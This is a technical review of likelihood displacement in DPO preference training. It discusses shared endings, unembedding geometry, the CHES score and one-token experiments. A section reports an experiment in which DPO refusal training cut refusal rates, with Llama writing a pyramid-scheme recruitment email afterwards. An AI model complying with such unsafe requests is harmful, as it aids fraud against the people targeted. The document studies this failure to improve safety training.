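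Yuan and colleagues derive that the chosen token's log-probability rises by ε(1 + p⁺ − p⁻) at the differing number. (The free-logit formula has 1 − p⁺ + p⁻ instead, and the two agree when the tokens are equally likely.) With equal probabilities the gain is ε, and the combined losses on seventeen shared tokens like the one above would exceed it. A long shared ending can therefore make the whole chosen response less likely even though DPO has corrected the only token that mattered. If the responses differ only at the end, no shared tokens follow the difference, so this loss does not occur.

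Yuan and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, with a dataset of tweets labelled by sentiment. The chosen response gave the correct label and the rejected response gave the opposite one. They varied only how many words followed the label:

- With the single word "Positive" or "Negative", the chosen response became more likely.
- With "Positive sentiment" against "Negative sentiment", the chosen response became less likely.
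- With "based on my judgement" added to both, it fell further.

The cosine between the two responses' gradients followed the same order. With single-word responses, it was negative for most of the run. With a shared ending, it was positive, and it was larger when the ending was longer. In a fourth version, with words on both sides of the label, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the identical words were almost parallel.

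In the two versions with shared endings, the inner product never exceeded the squared length of the chosen gradient, so the exact condition wasn't met. The chosen response still became less likely. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the first-order approximation was too loose. The experiment supports the claim that shared endings make this drop larger, but it doesn't validate the condition as a precise threshold.

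### Unembedding vectors

Razin and colleagues found that the chosen token's probability can fall even when responses are one token long, which shared endings can't explain. The explanation must involve changes in the hidden embedding, because Razin and colleagues prove that if the embedding is held fixed, the chosen token's log-probability changes in proportion to 1 − p⁺ + p⁻, as with free logits, so it can never fall. They argue from this that the squeezing effect isn't a full explanation, since Ren and Sutherland's proof also holds the input features fixed.

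A real network computes hidden embeddings through many layers, so it is hard to analyse how they change during training. Razin and colleagues simplify the problem with the unconstrained features model, which treats the hidden embedding of each text prefix as a separate vector that training can adjust directly, alongside the unembedding vectors. They also assume infinitely small training steps.

Let w⁺, w⁻ and w_z be the unembedding vectors of the chosen token, the rejected token and any token z. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction w⁺ − w⁻. Their first theorem says that the chosen token falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger this quantity is:

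$$\langle w^+, w^-\rangle + \sum_{z \neq +,-} p_z \,\langle w_z,\, w^+ - w^-\rangle$$

The first term measures how closely the chosen and rejected vectors align. The second measures how closely the other tokens align with the direction of movement, and likely tokens count for more. The theorem doesn't imply that the chosen token's probability must fall whenever this quantity is positive, because other terms raise that probability.

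The mechanism is easier to see if we rearrange the full expression. The contribution from moving the hidden embedding is

$$\sum_z p_z\,\langle w^+ - w_z,\; w^+ - w^-\rangle$$

Each term compares the change in the chosen token's logit with the change in another token's logit. The term for the rejected token always raises the chosen token's probability. The term for any third token lowers it if that token's logit rises more than the chosen token's. If enough probability is on such tokens, the chosen token becomes less likely overall.

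By the second theorem, the log-probability of each token z other than the chosen and rejected ones changes by an amount proportional to ⟨w_z, w⁺ − w⁻⟩, plus a term that is the same for all of these tokens. The tokens that gain most are therefore those whose vectors point along the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors, and they need not resemble the chosen token.

### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

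Suppose a model has only three tokens, with unembedding vectors fixed at (1, 0) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes". The hidden embedding starts at (2, −4), so the initial logits are 2 for "No", 0 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes".

"No" is the preferred response and "Never" the rejected one, so training moves the hidden embedding in the direction (1, 0) − (2, 1) = (−1, −1). When the embedding has moved by s times this vector, the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" are 2 − s, −3s and −2 + s. The logit of "No" therefore falls, that of "Never" falls three times as fast, and that of "Yes" rises.

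| s | Hidden embedding | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −4) | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, −4.5) | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | (1, −5) | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | (0.5, −5.5) | 0.73 | 0.005 | 0.27 |
| 2 | (0, −6) | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

"No" first becomes slightly more likely, because "Never" starts with 12% of the probability to lose and "Yes" is still too rare to gain much of it. The probability of "No" peaks when "Never" and "Yes" are equally likely. After that, "Yes" gains more than "Never" loses, and "No" falls by the difference. With beta at 0.1, the margin rises steadily from 0 to 0.4 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.513, so the loss would not show that "No" had started to become less likely.

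The vectors for "No" and "Never" both point to the right, but the one for "Never" points further to the right. Moving the hidden embedding away from "Never" therefore also moves it away from "No" and towards "Yes". If the two vectors had been identical, the hidden embedding wouldn't have moved at all.

This example isolates one of two effects. If the unembedding vectors could change too, they would add the protective effect from the fixed-embedding case. With these numbers and equal learning rates, that effect would be strong enough to make "No" more likely throughout. The theory shows how a chosen token can become less likely, but whether it does depends on how fast the different parts of the network change.

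Razin and colleagues checked whether the geometry of real unembedding vectors allows this. They split w⁺ − w⁻ into a part parallel to w⁺ and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer for every model and token pair they listed. Since directions among unembedding vectors often correspond to meaning, they argue that probability can move to tokens with an unrelated or opposite meaning. They observed such cases in their experiments with one-token responses.

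### Longer responses and the CHES score

In responses longer than one token, each position has its own hidden embedding, but all positions share the same unembedding vectors. When DPO changes those vectors to make a token in the rejected response less likely, the change also affects the chosen response wherever the hidden embeddings are similar. Training the unembedding vectors can therefore make the chosen response less likely, whereas with one-token responses it could only make the chosen token more likely.

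Let h⁺ₖ be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the k-th token of the chosen response, and h⁻ₖ the same for the rejected response. According to the third theorem of Razin and colleagues, the chosen response's log-probability falls faster the larger this quantity is:

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \alpha^-_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k, h^-_{k'}\rangle \;-\; \sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \alpha^+_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k, h^+_{k'}\rangle$$

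The first sum compares every position in the chosen response with every position in the rejected one. The second compares the positions in the chosen response with each other. The coefficients α lie between −2 and 2 and measure whether the model's prediction errors at two positions point the same way. For example, if the model splits its probability equally between the same two tokens at both positions, α is 0.5 when the token that comes next is the same at both and −0.5 when it differs.

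Computing all the coefficients would be cumbersome, so Razin and colleagues set every one of them to 1. The sums then simplify to the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h^+_k,\; \sum_{k'} h^-_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h^+_k \Big\|^2$$

The score is calculated from two vectors, the sum of the chosen response's hidden embeddings and the same sum for the rejected response. It equals their inner product minus the squared length of the chosen response's vector. If the sums are (3, 1) for the chosen response and (4, 3) for the rejected one, the inner product is 15, the squared length is 10 and the score is 5. A higher score should mean a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood. Computing the score takes one forward pass per response and no gradients.

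The CHES score has the same form as the gradient condition, with summed hidden embeddings in place of gradients. It also has the same asymmetry, so swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the example changes the score from 5 to −10. Two identical responses score 0, which is far from the highest possible value. CHES therefore measures similarity only in a loose sense. The score is high when the rejected response's vector extends beyond the chosen one's in the same direction, as "Never" extends beyond "No".

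### What the score leaves out

Just over 69% of the coefficients were positive, averaged over three models and two datasets, so setting all of them to 1 gives many the wrong sign. It also ignores differences in their size. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the number of negative coefficients is not negligible, and they justify the simplification with experiments. The score also omits the unembedding vectors, although these alone explain the "No" and "Never" example.

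A larger limitation of the unconstrained features model is that it gives each prefix its own hidden embedding, so training on the rejected response can't directly change the chosen response's embeddings after the two diverge. In a real network it can, because the same layers compute the embeddings for both. The theory also describes the change at a single moment, while a training run may last thousands of steps.

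The score also treats each pair in isolation, but other pairs in the dataset can lower the chosen response's probability. Razin and colleagues analyse this for one-token responses. Suppose one pair prefers "No" to "Never", and a pair for another prompt prefers "Yes" to "Sure". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.10 and "Sure" 0.02 after the first prompt, training on the second pair makes "No" less likely there if the two prompts' hidden embeddings have a positive inner product. The preferences don't conflict, but "Yes" gains probability after the first prompt too, which leaves less for "No". The inner products were positive for every pair of prompts they checked in the one-token dataset, in all three models. This fits the finding of Tajwar and colleagues that training on more prompts can turn a rise in the chosen response's probability into a fall.

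*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a related effect with longer responses. Training on one pair also raised the likelihood of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one. When training used many pairs, the gradients from one pair affected related responses in others. The paper calls this semantic spillover and suggests it as a potential cause of displacement.

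### The percentile test

If CHES captures why chosen responses become less likely, then training on high-scoring pairs should lower their likelihood more than training on low-scoring pairs. Razin and colleagues tested this with OLMo 1B, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, using a random sample of 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and 9,691 human-labeled pairs from AlpacaFarm. They excluded pairs with an empty or overlong prompt or an empty response.

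For each model, they ranked the pairs in a dataset by CHES score and took five groups of 512 pairs: those with the lowest scores, those with the highest, and groups centred on the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each group for one epoch (16 updates with 32 pairs per batch), with beta at 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. They then measured the change in the average log-probability of the group's chosen responses, averaged over three runs.

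On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how far the likelihood of their chosen responses fell. Chosen responses became much less likely in the highest-scoring groups and more likely in the lowest-scoring ones. The researchers report similar results on AlpacaFarm, with IPO in place of DPO, and with the learning rate multiplied by five or halved.

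They repeated the procedure with two other measures of similarity: edit distance, normalized for length, and the inner product of the final hidden embeddings, which the model computes after reading each complete response. Neither predicted the fall in the chosen responses' likelihood. In almost every group, the chosen responses became more likely, and the few falls were minor.

This is strong evidence that the score can sort groups of pairs, because the researchers chose the groups before training and deliberately changed nothing else. It is weaker evidence about individual pairs, since an average over 512 pairs can hide a lot of variation. The experiment also used sixteen updates at a low learning rate, where a theory of instantaneous change should work best. A full run is a harder test, particularly because the hidden embeddings, and therefore the scores, change during training.

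### Length as a possible confound

The CHES score sums hidden embeddings without dividing by the number of tokens, so it depends on response length. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score.

Length alone could have a large effect on the score. If every inner product had the same value c, regardless of what the responses meant, a pair with a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would score 100 × (150 − 100) × c = 5,000c. With the lengths reversed, it would score 150 × (100 − 150) × c = −7,500c. Razin and colleagues noticed this pattern in their data, where high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response and low-scoring pairs a longer chosen one.

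Length may directly affect how far the chosen response's likelihood falls. A longer rejected response contributes more downward pushes, while a longer chosen response contributes more upward pushes and has more tokens whose log-probabilities can rise. If so, the correlation with length is part of how the CHES score works. But the percentile test didn't compare CHES with the simplest alternative, the difference in length between the two responses, so we don't know how much the hidden embeddings add.

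Razin and colleagues measured the similarity between chosen and rejected responses to unsafe requests, using a score based on the model's hidden embeddings, averaged over each response rather than summed. Pairs in which both responses refused or both complied tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant responses, made the chosen responses less likely.

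### Does the test refute the edit-distance claim?

Razin and colleagues accept that Pal and colleagues showed, in controlled settings, that a small edit distance can cause displacement, but they conclude that edit distance isn't informative more generally. Both findings can be right, because the argument about shared endings concerns almost identical responses. Few pairs in UltraFeedback are likely to be that close, since different models usually wrote the two responses, and even the pairs with the smallest edit distance may differ in many places. On MetaMath, where the chosen and rejected solutions are very similar, Xie and colleagues found that DPO made the chosen ones less likely.

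Edit distance and the inner product of the final hidden embeddings both stay the same if the chosen and rejected responses swap places. Symmetric measures like these can indicate how strongly two responses interact, but not which one's likelihood will move in the wrong direction. The gradient condition does change when the responses are swapped, because it depends on which response has the longer gradient.

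Researchers who attribute the fall in the preferred response's likelihood to similarity don't always mean the same thing by "similarity", as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* also points out. Pal and colleagues mean shared tokens, while Yang and colleagues mean similarity in meaning. Responses can share tokens and still have opposite meanings, as "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment" do.

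Similarity can also be measured by the difference in quality between the responses. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a pair difficult if a language model gave its two responses similar ratings. They divided UltraFeedback into three levels of difficulty and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Training on more difficult pairs led to a lower win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and slower growth in the margin. They suggest displacement as a reason, but the training curves for this comparison show only the loss, the margin and how often the implicit reward ordered the pairs correctly, not whether the chosen responses became less likely. Two responses can also have similar ratings without being alike in any other way.

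Pang and colleagues also found that difficult pairs still improved the model when it was trained on the chosen responses with SFT instead of on the pairs with DPO, so discarding such pairs may lose something useful. Razin and colleagues leave open whether removing pairs with high CHES scores would help in general instruction-following.

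## Which responses gain the probability that the chosen response loses?

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, too many to check each one for a gain in probability. Researchers therefore look at a small part of the distribution, and any way of choosing that part can miss responses that gained.

- One-token answers let researchers read off the probability of every possible answer, but few real tasks have answers that short.
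- A probe set is a fixed list of responses whose log-probabilities they track. It can include very unlikely responses, but it can't reveal a gain by a response that nobody put on the list.
- Samples show what the model actually writes. A response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of turning up in 500 samples.
- Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, shows one response per prompt and nothing about the rest.

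Ren and Sutherland's probe set did not include the responses that gained probability, and they found the gain only by looking at the model's top token at each position.

### The one-token experiments

Razin and colleagues trained models to answer with a single token, so they could see the whole distribution over responses. They used 1,000 prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements for testing a model's behavioural traits. Each prompt asks whether the model would make a given statement, which either fits or conflicts with the view that the ends justify the means. One epoch of SFT taught the models to answer with words like "No", "Never" or "Maybe" if the statement fitted that view, and with words like "Yes" or "Sure" if it didn't.

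The researchers then ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt and one pair of tokens. They did this ten times for each pair, with different prompts, and kept only the runs in which the loss never rose. In the table, ␣ stands for a leading space. The largest fall is the biggest drop in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs. The gains are measured from the start of DPO.

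| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall | Main gains by step 5 | Main gains by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Yes +0.87 | ␣Yes +0.60, Yes +0.18, ␣yes +0.13 |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes +0.40 | ␣No +0.44, ␣no +0.40 |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Yes +0.88 | Yes +0.71, ␣Yes +0.19 |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | No +0.82 | No +0.84 |
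| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Yes +0.53 | ␣yes +0.69, yes +0.26 |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Sure +0.79 | Sure +0.86 |

When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, probability moved mainly to the chosen token or other spellings of it, which is harmless. Opposites of the chosen token gained probability only when the chosen and rejected tokens were similar. The clearest case is OLMo trained to prefer "No" over "Never", where "Yes" gained in all eight remaining runs. The other two cases are weaker. With Gemma, "Yeah" gained 0.13 in one run out of ten and "yes" gained about 0.004 in two. With Llama, "No", "Never" and "Maybe" were each among the top three gainers in one run out of five.

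By step 25, none of the opposites was still among the top three gainers in any of these runs, and OLMo's probability had shifted to "no" and "No" with a leading space. This is only partly reassuring, because a normal training run may go through each pair just once, so the early steps could matter more than the later ones.

The falls are also less lasting than they look, because they are measured from a peak that the chosen token reached during training. Llama's "Yes" gained 0.53 in the first five steps, so it must have begun below about 0.47, not at 0.99. In four of the six rows, the chosen token was among the top three gainers at step 100 in every remaining run. In those rows it ended above its starting probability, so the full run doesn't meet the definition of likelihood displacement. Llama's "Yes" probably ended well below its starting probability, since its spelling variants had taken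 about 0.97 of the probability by step 100.

Similar swings occurred without SFT. In the most extreme case, Llama was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", and the probability of "Sure" had risen by 0.88 by step 5. By step 25, "certain" with a leading space had gained 0.93 while "Sure" fell, but by step 100 "Sure" was 0.99 above its starting probability. Responses opposite in meaning to the preferred one gained probability less often without SFT, but "Yes" gained 0.40 by step 5 in seven of the ten runs that trained Gemma to prefer "No" to "Never".

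With IPO instead of DPO and a learning rate ten times lower, most of the drops in the preferred response's probability were between 0.01 and 0.25. The exception was again OLMo trained to prefer "No" over "Never", where the probability of "No" fell by 0.87. In all ten runs, "Yes" had gained 0.50 by step 25, but "no" with a leading space later overtook it.

Very few tokens gained probability. In some runs, only one or two tokens in the vocabulary became more likely, so the list of the three largest gains included tokens whose probability had fallen by a negligible amount. The squeezing effect predicts this kind of concentration of gains in a few tokens.

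### Responses that appear in no pair

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* argues that DPO tends to favour responses outside its training data. In its constructed example, the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and never gives a third. The training data include only the first two, with the first preferred to the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss because the rejected response has a probability of 0, even though the policy gives the third response 90% of the time. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF, can't produce this policy because its KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never gives.

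Ma and colleagues object that if an unseen response has zero probability under the reference model, DPO can't produce it. Training starts from the reference model, and they prove that the response's probability stays at zero. They suspect that PPO's advantage comes from its penalty for moving away from the reference model, not from a flaw in the DPO loss.

The original example and the objection can both be right, because the first is about which policies minimise the loss and the second is about which ones training can reach. Neither is enough to determine what happens in a language model, where the softmax gives every response some probability. If the third response started with a probability of 0.001, the proof would no longer apply and the loss would still allow the bad policy. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) has a similar example in which the third response is far worse than the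 other two and all the training data come from the reference model. The loss can improve while most of the probability is on the worst response, so on-policy data alone don't remove the problem.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* also reports that DPO training raised the probability of several responses that the preference data didn't cover, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The experiment used a small neural network and eight prompts with eight possible responses each, and the preference data covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. PPO's reward model also scored some uncovered responses too highly, but the KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

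In their experiments with language models, the same researchers measured the quality of outputs instead of probabilities. They trained Code Llama 34B with DPO on correct and incorrect solutions from CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems. After one epoch, the model solved none of the test problems and wrote a lot of meaningless code. The SFT model solved 15.2% of them and the PPO model 22.4%, when each could generate 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten. Meaningless code presumably resembles neither the correct nor the incorrect solutions, so this is good evidence that DPO can move a model far from its training data, but it doesn't show that the correct solutions had become less likely.

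*Rethinking DPO* comes closer to a measurement for long responses by tracking the logarithm of the chosen and rejected responses' combined probability. This gradually declined under DPO, from which the paper infers that responses outside the data, including irrelevant ones, gained probability. The inference is true but not very informative, because the other responses to a prompt have nearly all the probability anyway. The combined probability can't show how that probability is divided among them, which is what matters.

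*Stable Preference Optimization* tracked an unlabelled response during DPO on a small probe set. It sampled 500 responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and used the five most likely correct ones as preferred responses and five incorrect ones as rejected. The model's single most likely response was in neither group, yet it became more likely during training. The preferred responses also became more likely, so this wasn't displacement, but it shows that a model's most likely response can gain probability without being preferred in any training pair. *Gradient-Gated DPO* describes a similar concentration on high-confidence outputs in Pythia 410M while the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely. Outputs that were already unlikely fell disproportionately far.

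### A few tokens with very large falls

Some tokens in a response lose much more probability than others. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) measured the change in log-probability at each token after training on UltraFeedback. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the largest fall within a response was typically around 10, which makes a token about 22,000 times less likely.

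Their counts for two other models support the claim that these outliers account for most of the fall. In OLMo 7B, 1.8% of tokens fell by more than 2, and their average fall was 5.9. In Mistral 7B, the share was 4.9% and the average fall was 4.1. Multiplying each share by its average fall puts the outliers' contribution at about two thirds of the total net fall in both models.

Full stops, line breaks and words such as "the" and "and" were among the most frequent outliers, possibly because the model had changed its formatting or phrasing rather than its meaning. But these tokens are common in any text, and the counts don't show whether they were outliers more often than their frequency would predict. If a likely token becomes 22,000 times less likely, nearly all of its probability must move to other tokens at that position. Im and colleagues didn't record which tokens gained it, but doing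 so would be a practical way to study long responses.

They trace displacement to the partition function, the normalising sum Z(x) that cancels in the derivation of DPO. In their example, a model gives responses A, B and C likelihoods of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and training prefers B to A. Suppose the likelihoods of A and B fall to 0.02 and 0.10 while C's stays at 0.3. Dividing by their new sum, 0.42, gives B a probability of about 0.24 and C about 0.71, so C gains probability although training never involved it.

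This describes where the probability goes, but it doesn't explain why A and B both fall. A softmax model's probabilities always sum to one, so its partition function can't literally shrink. The paper's explanation of the outliers also has a gap. According to the paper, unlikely tokens dominate the update because their gradients contain a factor of one over the token's probability. But that factor cancels, as it does for whole responses. The gradient on a token's own logit is proportional to one minus its probability, so it is about twice as large for a very unlikely token as for a token with probability 0.5, not millions of times larger.

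Their remedy, N-DPO, averages log-probabilities over the length of each response and adds a penalty:

$$\lambda\left(\ln\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)^2$$

Here π̄ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the π̄ values of the chosen and rejected responses add up to the same total as under the reference model. Suppose both responses are 100 tokens long and start with a log-probability of −100, and the chosen one falls to −120 while the rejected one falls to −180. Their total drops from 0.74 to 0.47. If the rejected response stayed at −180, the chosen one would have to rise to about −56 to restore the total. The penalty therefore protects the chosen response, but it does not limit which other responses gain probability.

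| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, N-DPO | Other benchmarks, DPO | Other benchmarks, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.7 | 25.5 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7 | 25.0 | −3.3 | +3.0 |
| OLMo 7B | 9.0 | 9.9 | −1.6 | +0.7 |

The AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates adjusted for length, and the other columns give the average change from the starting model on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. N-DPO did better throughout. Llama's relative gain on AlpacaEval 2 is about 15%, although the paper claims more than 20%. Adding the same penalty to SimPO, a related loss without a reference model, raised the AlpacaEval 2 score for OLMo but slightly lowered it for the other two models.

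Smaller falls in likelihood probably did not cause these improvements. With Llama, N-DPO did keep the chosen responses' likelihood roughly constant and shrink the outliers. With Mistral, the average outlier fell further under N-DPO (6.0) than under DPO (4.1), yet the scores improved. With OLMo, the worst outliers shrank, but the average token fell further than under DPO. The selected N-DPO runs also used learning rates about three times higher. When Im and colleagues removed only the penalty and kept the length averaging, the AlpacaEval 2 score dropped by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

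### When the gainers are good

Razin and colleagues derived a formula for how fast any response gains or loses probability, based on how its hidden embeddings align with those of the chosen and rejected responses. They acknowledge that it is hard to use the formula to describe which kinds of response gain probability or to tell whether displacement will be benign.

The best predictor so far of which responses gain probability is how likely they already are under the model. If the model's most likely response is good, a shift towards it may do no harm, and it may even be better than the chosen response. If it is wrong, DPO can reinforce the mistake. Similar chosen and rejected responses carry an extra risk, because the difference between their unembedding vectors can point towards an opposite meaning.

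The DPO loss does not steer probability towards good responses outside the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that if the dataset contains no high-quality responses, DPO has no direct signal to make them more likely. Because the model uses the same weights for all responses, training on the chosen ones can still raise the probability of good responses outside the data, but it can also raise the probability of bad ones.

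For long responses, the kind of displacement is easiest to identify when every output falls into one of two classes. Refusal training comes close to this, since a judge can label each response to an unsafe request as a refusal or as compliance.

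## Can training a model to refuse make it refuse less?

It did in one experiment. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, and both ended up refusing far fewer of them. Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 74.4% of the training prompts before DPO and 33.4% afterwards. For Gemma 2B IT, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The falls were similar on prompts held out of training.

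### The set-up

The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests for testing whether models refuse. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) reports, using more than 7,000 human labels, that a fine-tuned model with seven billion parameters can judge refusals about as accurately as a model on the scale of GPT-4. Razin and colleagues used the benchmark's judge model both to label their training data and to measure the results.

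The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers took 450 prompts, dropped 15 that lacked a human-labelled refusal or non-refusal, and split the rest into 85% for training (about 370) and 15% for testing (about 65).
2. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, so the data were on-policy.
3. The judge labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one response refused, it became the chosen one.
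4. If both refused, or neither did, a reward model called PairRM picked the chosen response.
5. Each model trained on its own pairs for one epoch, with 32 pairs per batch. That makes about 12 updates.
6. The judge then labelled new responses from the trained models.

The researchers tried five learning rates and kept the largest one at which the loss was lower after the epoch than before it. This was 5 × 10⁻⁶ for both models.

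The trained models gave harmful answers, not just vague ones. One prompt asked for an email to recruit retired women into a healthcare pyramid scheme. Both of Llama's original responses were refusals, but after DPO it wrote the email.

### Pairs with two refusals

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the reward model only ranked one refusal above another. In the pyramid-scheme pair, the chosen response begins "I cannot write an email" and the rejected one begins "I can't help you". Both then offer to help with something else, in identical words, so the preference between them contains no information about whether to refuse.

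In a talk on the experiment, Razin and colleagues compare such pairs to "No" and "Never". DPO lowers the probability of the rejected refusal, and because the model represents the two refusals similarly, the chosen one becomes less likely too. Other refusals resemble both, so they probably become less likely as well. Any probability that refusals lose as a group goes to responses that don't refuse, mainly ones that comply. Complying wasn't a remote possibility even before DPO, when Gemma failed to refuse about 20% of the training prompts and Llama about 26%.

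This explanation doesn't account for the change in how the response begins. Both refusals in the pyramid-scheme pair begin with "I", after the same prompt, so the upward and downward pushes on that token cancel exactly, and the pair has no direct effect on how likely the model is to start with "I". But the email that Llama wrote after DPO starts differently, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a response's first token largely determines whether it is safe. The change must have carried over from later positions or from other pairs, and the experiment doesn't show how.

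### Pairs with two non-refusals

Training only on pairs in which both responses were refusals, or only on pairs in which neither was, lowered both refusal rates and the likelihood of the chosen responses, as training on the full dataset had.

The result for non-refusals is harder to explain. If DPO makes two compliant responses less likely, refusals should become more likely, just as compliance does when two refusals become less likely. Perhaps the upward push on the chosen response taught the model to comply in general, even though that exact response became less likely. Razin and colleagues describe the models as trained with the sole purpose of refusing, but the chosen response in these pairs does what the unsafe prompt asks, so part of the dataset rewarded compliance.

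Refusals may also be easy to lose without likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues cite five earlier papers in which supervised fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data made models less safe. Some of the drop in refusals in their own experiment could come from this general fragility instead.

In perhaps 30 of Llama's 370 pairs, the preferred response was a refusal and the other was not, which is the preference the training was meant to teach. This is a rough estimate from the percentages. If 70% of the pairs had two refusals and 74.4% of all responses were refusals, then about 9% of the pairs had one of each and about 21% had no refusal. If the share with two refusals was higher than 70%, the mixed group would be even smaller.

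The reward model's taste doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers broke ties at random instead, the results were similar.

### Three attempts to prevent the fall

The researchers compared ordinary DPO with three alternatives. One added an SFT term to the loss, with a weight tuned for the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. Another used "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, in which the chosen response was always a refusal and the rejected one never was. Various models had written these responses, and people had labelled them.

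The last alternative kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-averaged CHES scores. This version of the score tends to be low for pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal.

| Training | Learning rate | Chosen log-probability, Gemma | Chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
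| DPO on gold pairs | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, and by more than with an SFT term |

The log-probability columns give the average change over three runs. If a fall of 48 were spread evenly over a 25-token refusal, each token would become nearly seven times less likely. But some chosen responses comply rather than refuse, and these can be up to 512 tokens long, so they may account for much of the average.

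Training on the filtered data gave the better refusal rates, even though the chosen responses became much less likely. The SFT term made those responses more likely but improved refusal rates less. Filtering seems to have made displacement benign, with probability moving from the chosen refusals to other refusals. The log-probability of the chosen response would have been a misleading guide to which model was safer.

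In the earlier percentile test on UltraFeedback, the chosen responses in the lowest-scoring groups became more likely. The refusal training here used a learning rate fifty times higher, which may explain the difference.

The SFT term may have helped less because it raises the probability of every chosen response, including those that comply with an unsafe request. A filter that removes most pairs in which neither response is a refusal avoids this problem.

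The results with IPO were similar. The chosen responses became less likely with the full dataset (by 73.4 for Gemma and 65.9 for Llama) and with the filtered one (by 45.9 for Gemma and 29.2 for Llama). They became more likely with the SFT term or the gold pairs. Filtering again counteracted the loss of refusals.

### What the filtering result can show

Razin and colleagues got similar results when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more. This fits the idea that pairs of similar responses cause the harm. If only about 9% of Llama's pairs had one refusal and one non-refusal, any much larger selection would have to include many pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals.

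But filtering also shortened the training. Five per cent of the 370 pairs is about 18, less than one batch, so one epoch with the settings that Razin and colleagues report is a single update, compared with about 12 on the full dataset. Fifteen per cent is about 55 pairs, or two updates. The fall returned when more than 15% of the pairs were kept, which could reflect longer training as well as worse pairs. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would have been a useful control, but none of the four versions did this.

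The runs on non-refusals are some evidence that the type of pair matters. At most 30% of the pairs had two non-refusals, so those runs can't have had more than about four updates, yet refusal rates still dropped. The successful filtered runs were similar in length, though not identical.

It is also unclear how much the CHES score adds to the judge's labels. The researchers already knew which pairs had one refusal and one non-refusal, and could have kept those without computing any embeddings. The gold dataset comes closest to testing selection by labels alone because all its pairs are mixed, but other models wrote its responses and the learning rate was five times lower. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* interprets the work as a whole with suitable caution, saying that similar pairs might contribute more to displacement than others.

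### Would it happen in ordinary safety training?

Falls of 26 and 41 percentage points are too large to be noise, and they occurred in two models from different developers. But the dataset was unusually small, and the learning rate was the highest at which training still lowered the loss. That rate was about eight times the one Yang and colleagues used to train Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback. The models had two and eight billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to much larger ones. Razin and colleagues don't claim that catastrophic displacement always happens.

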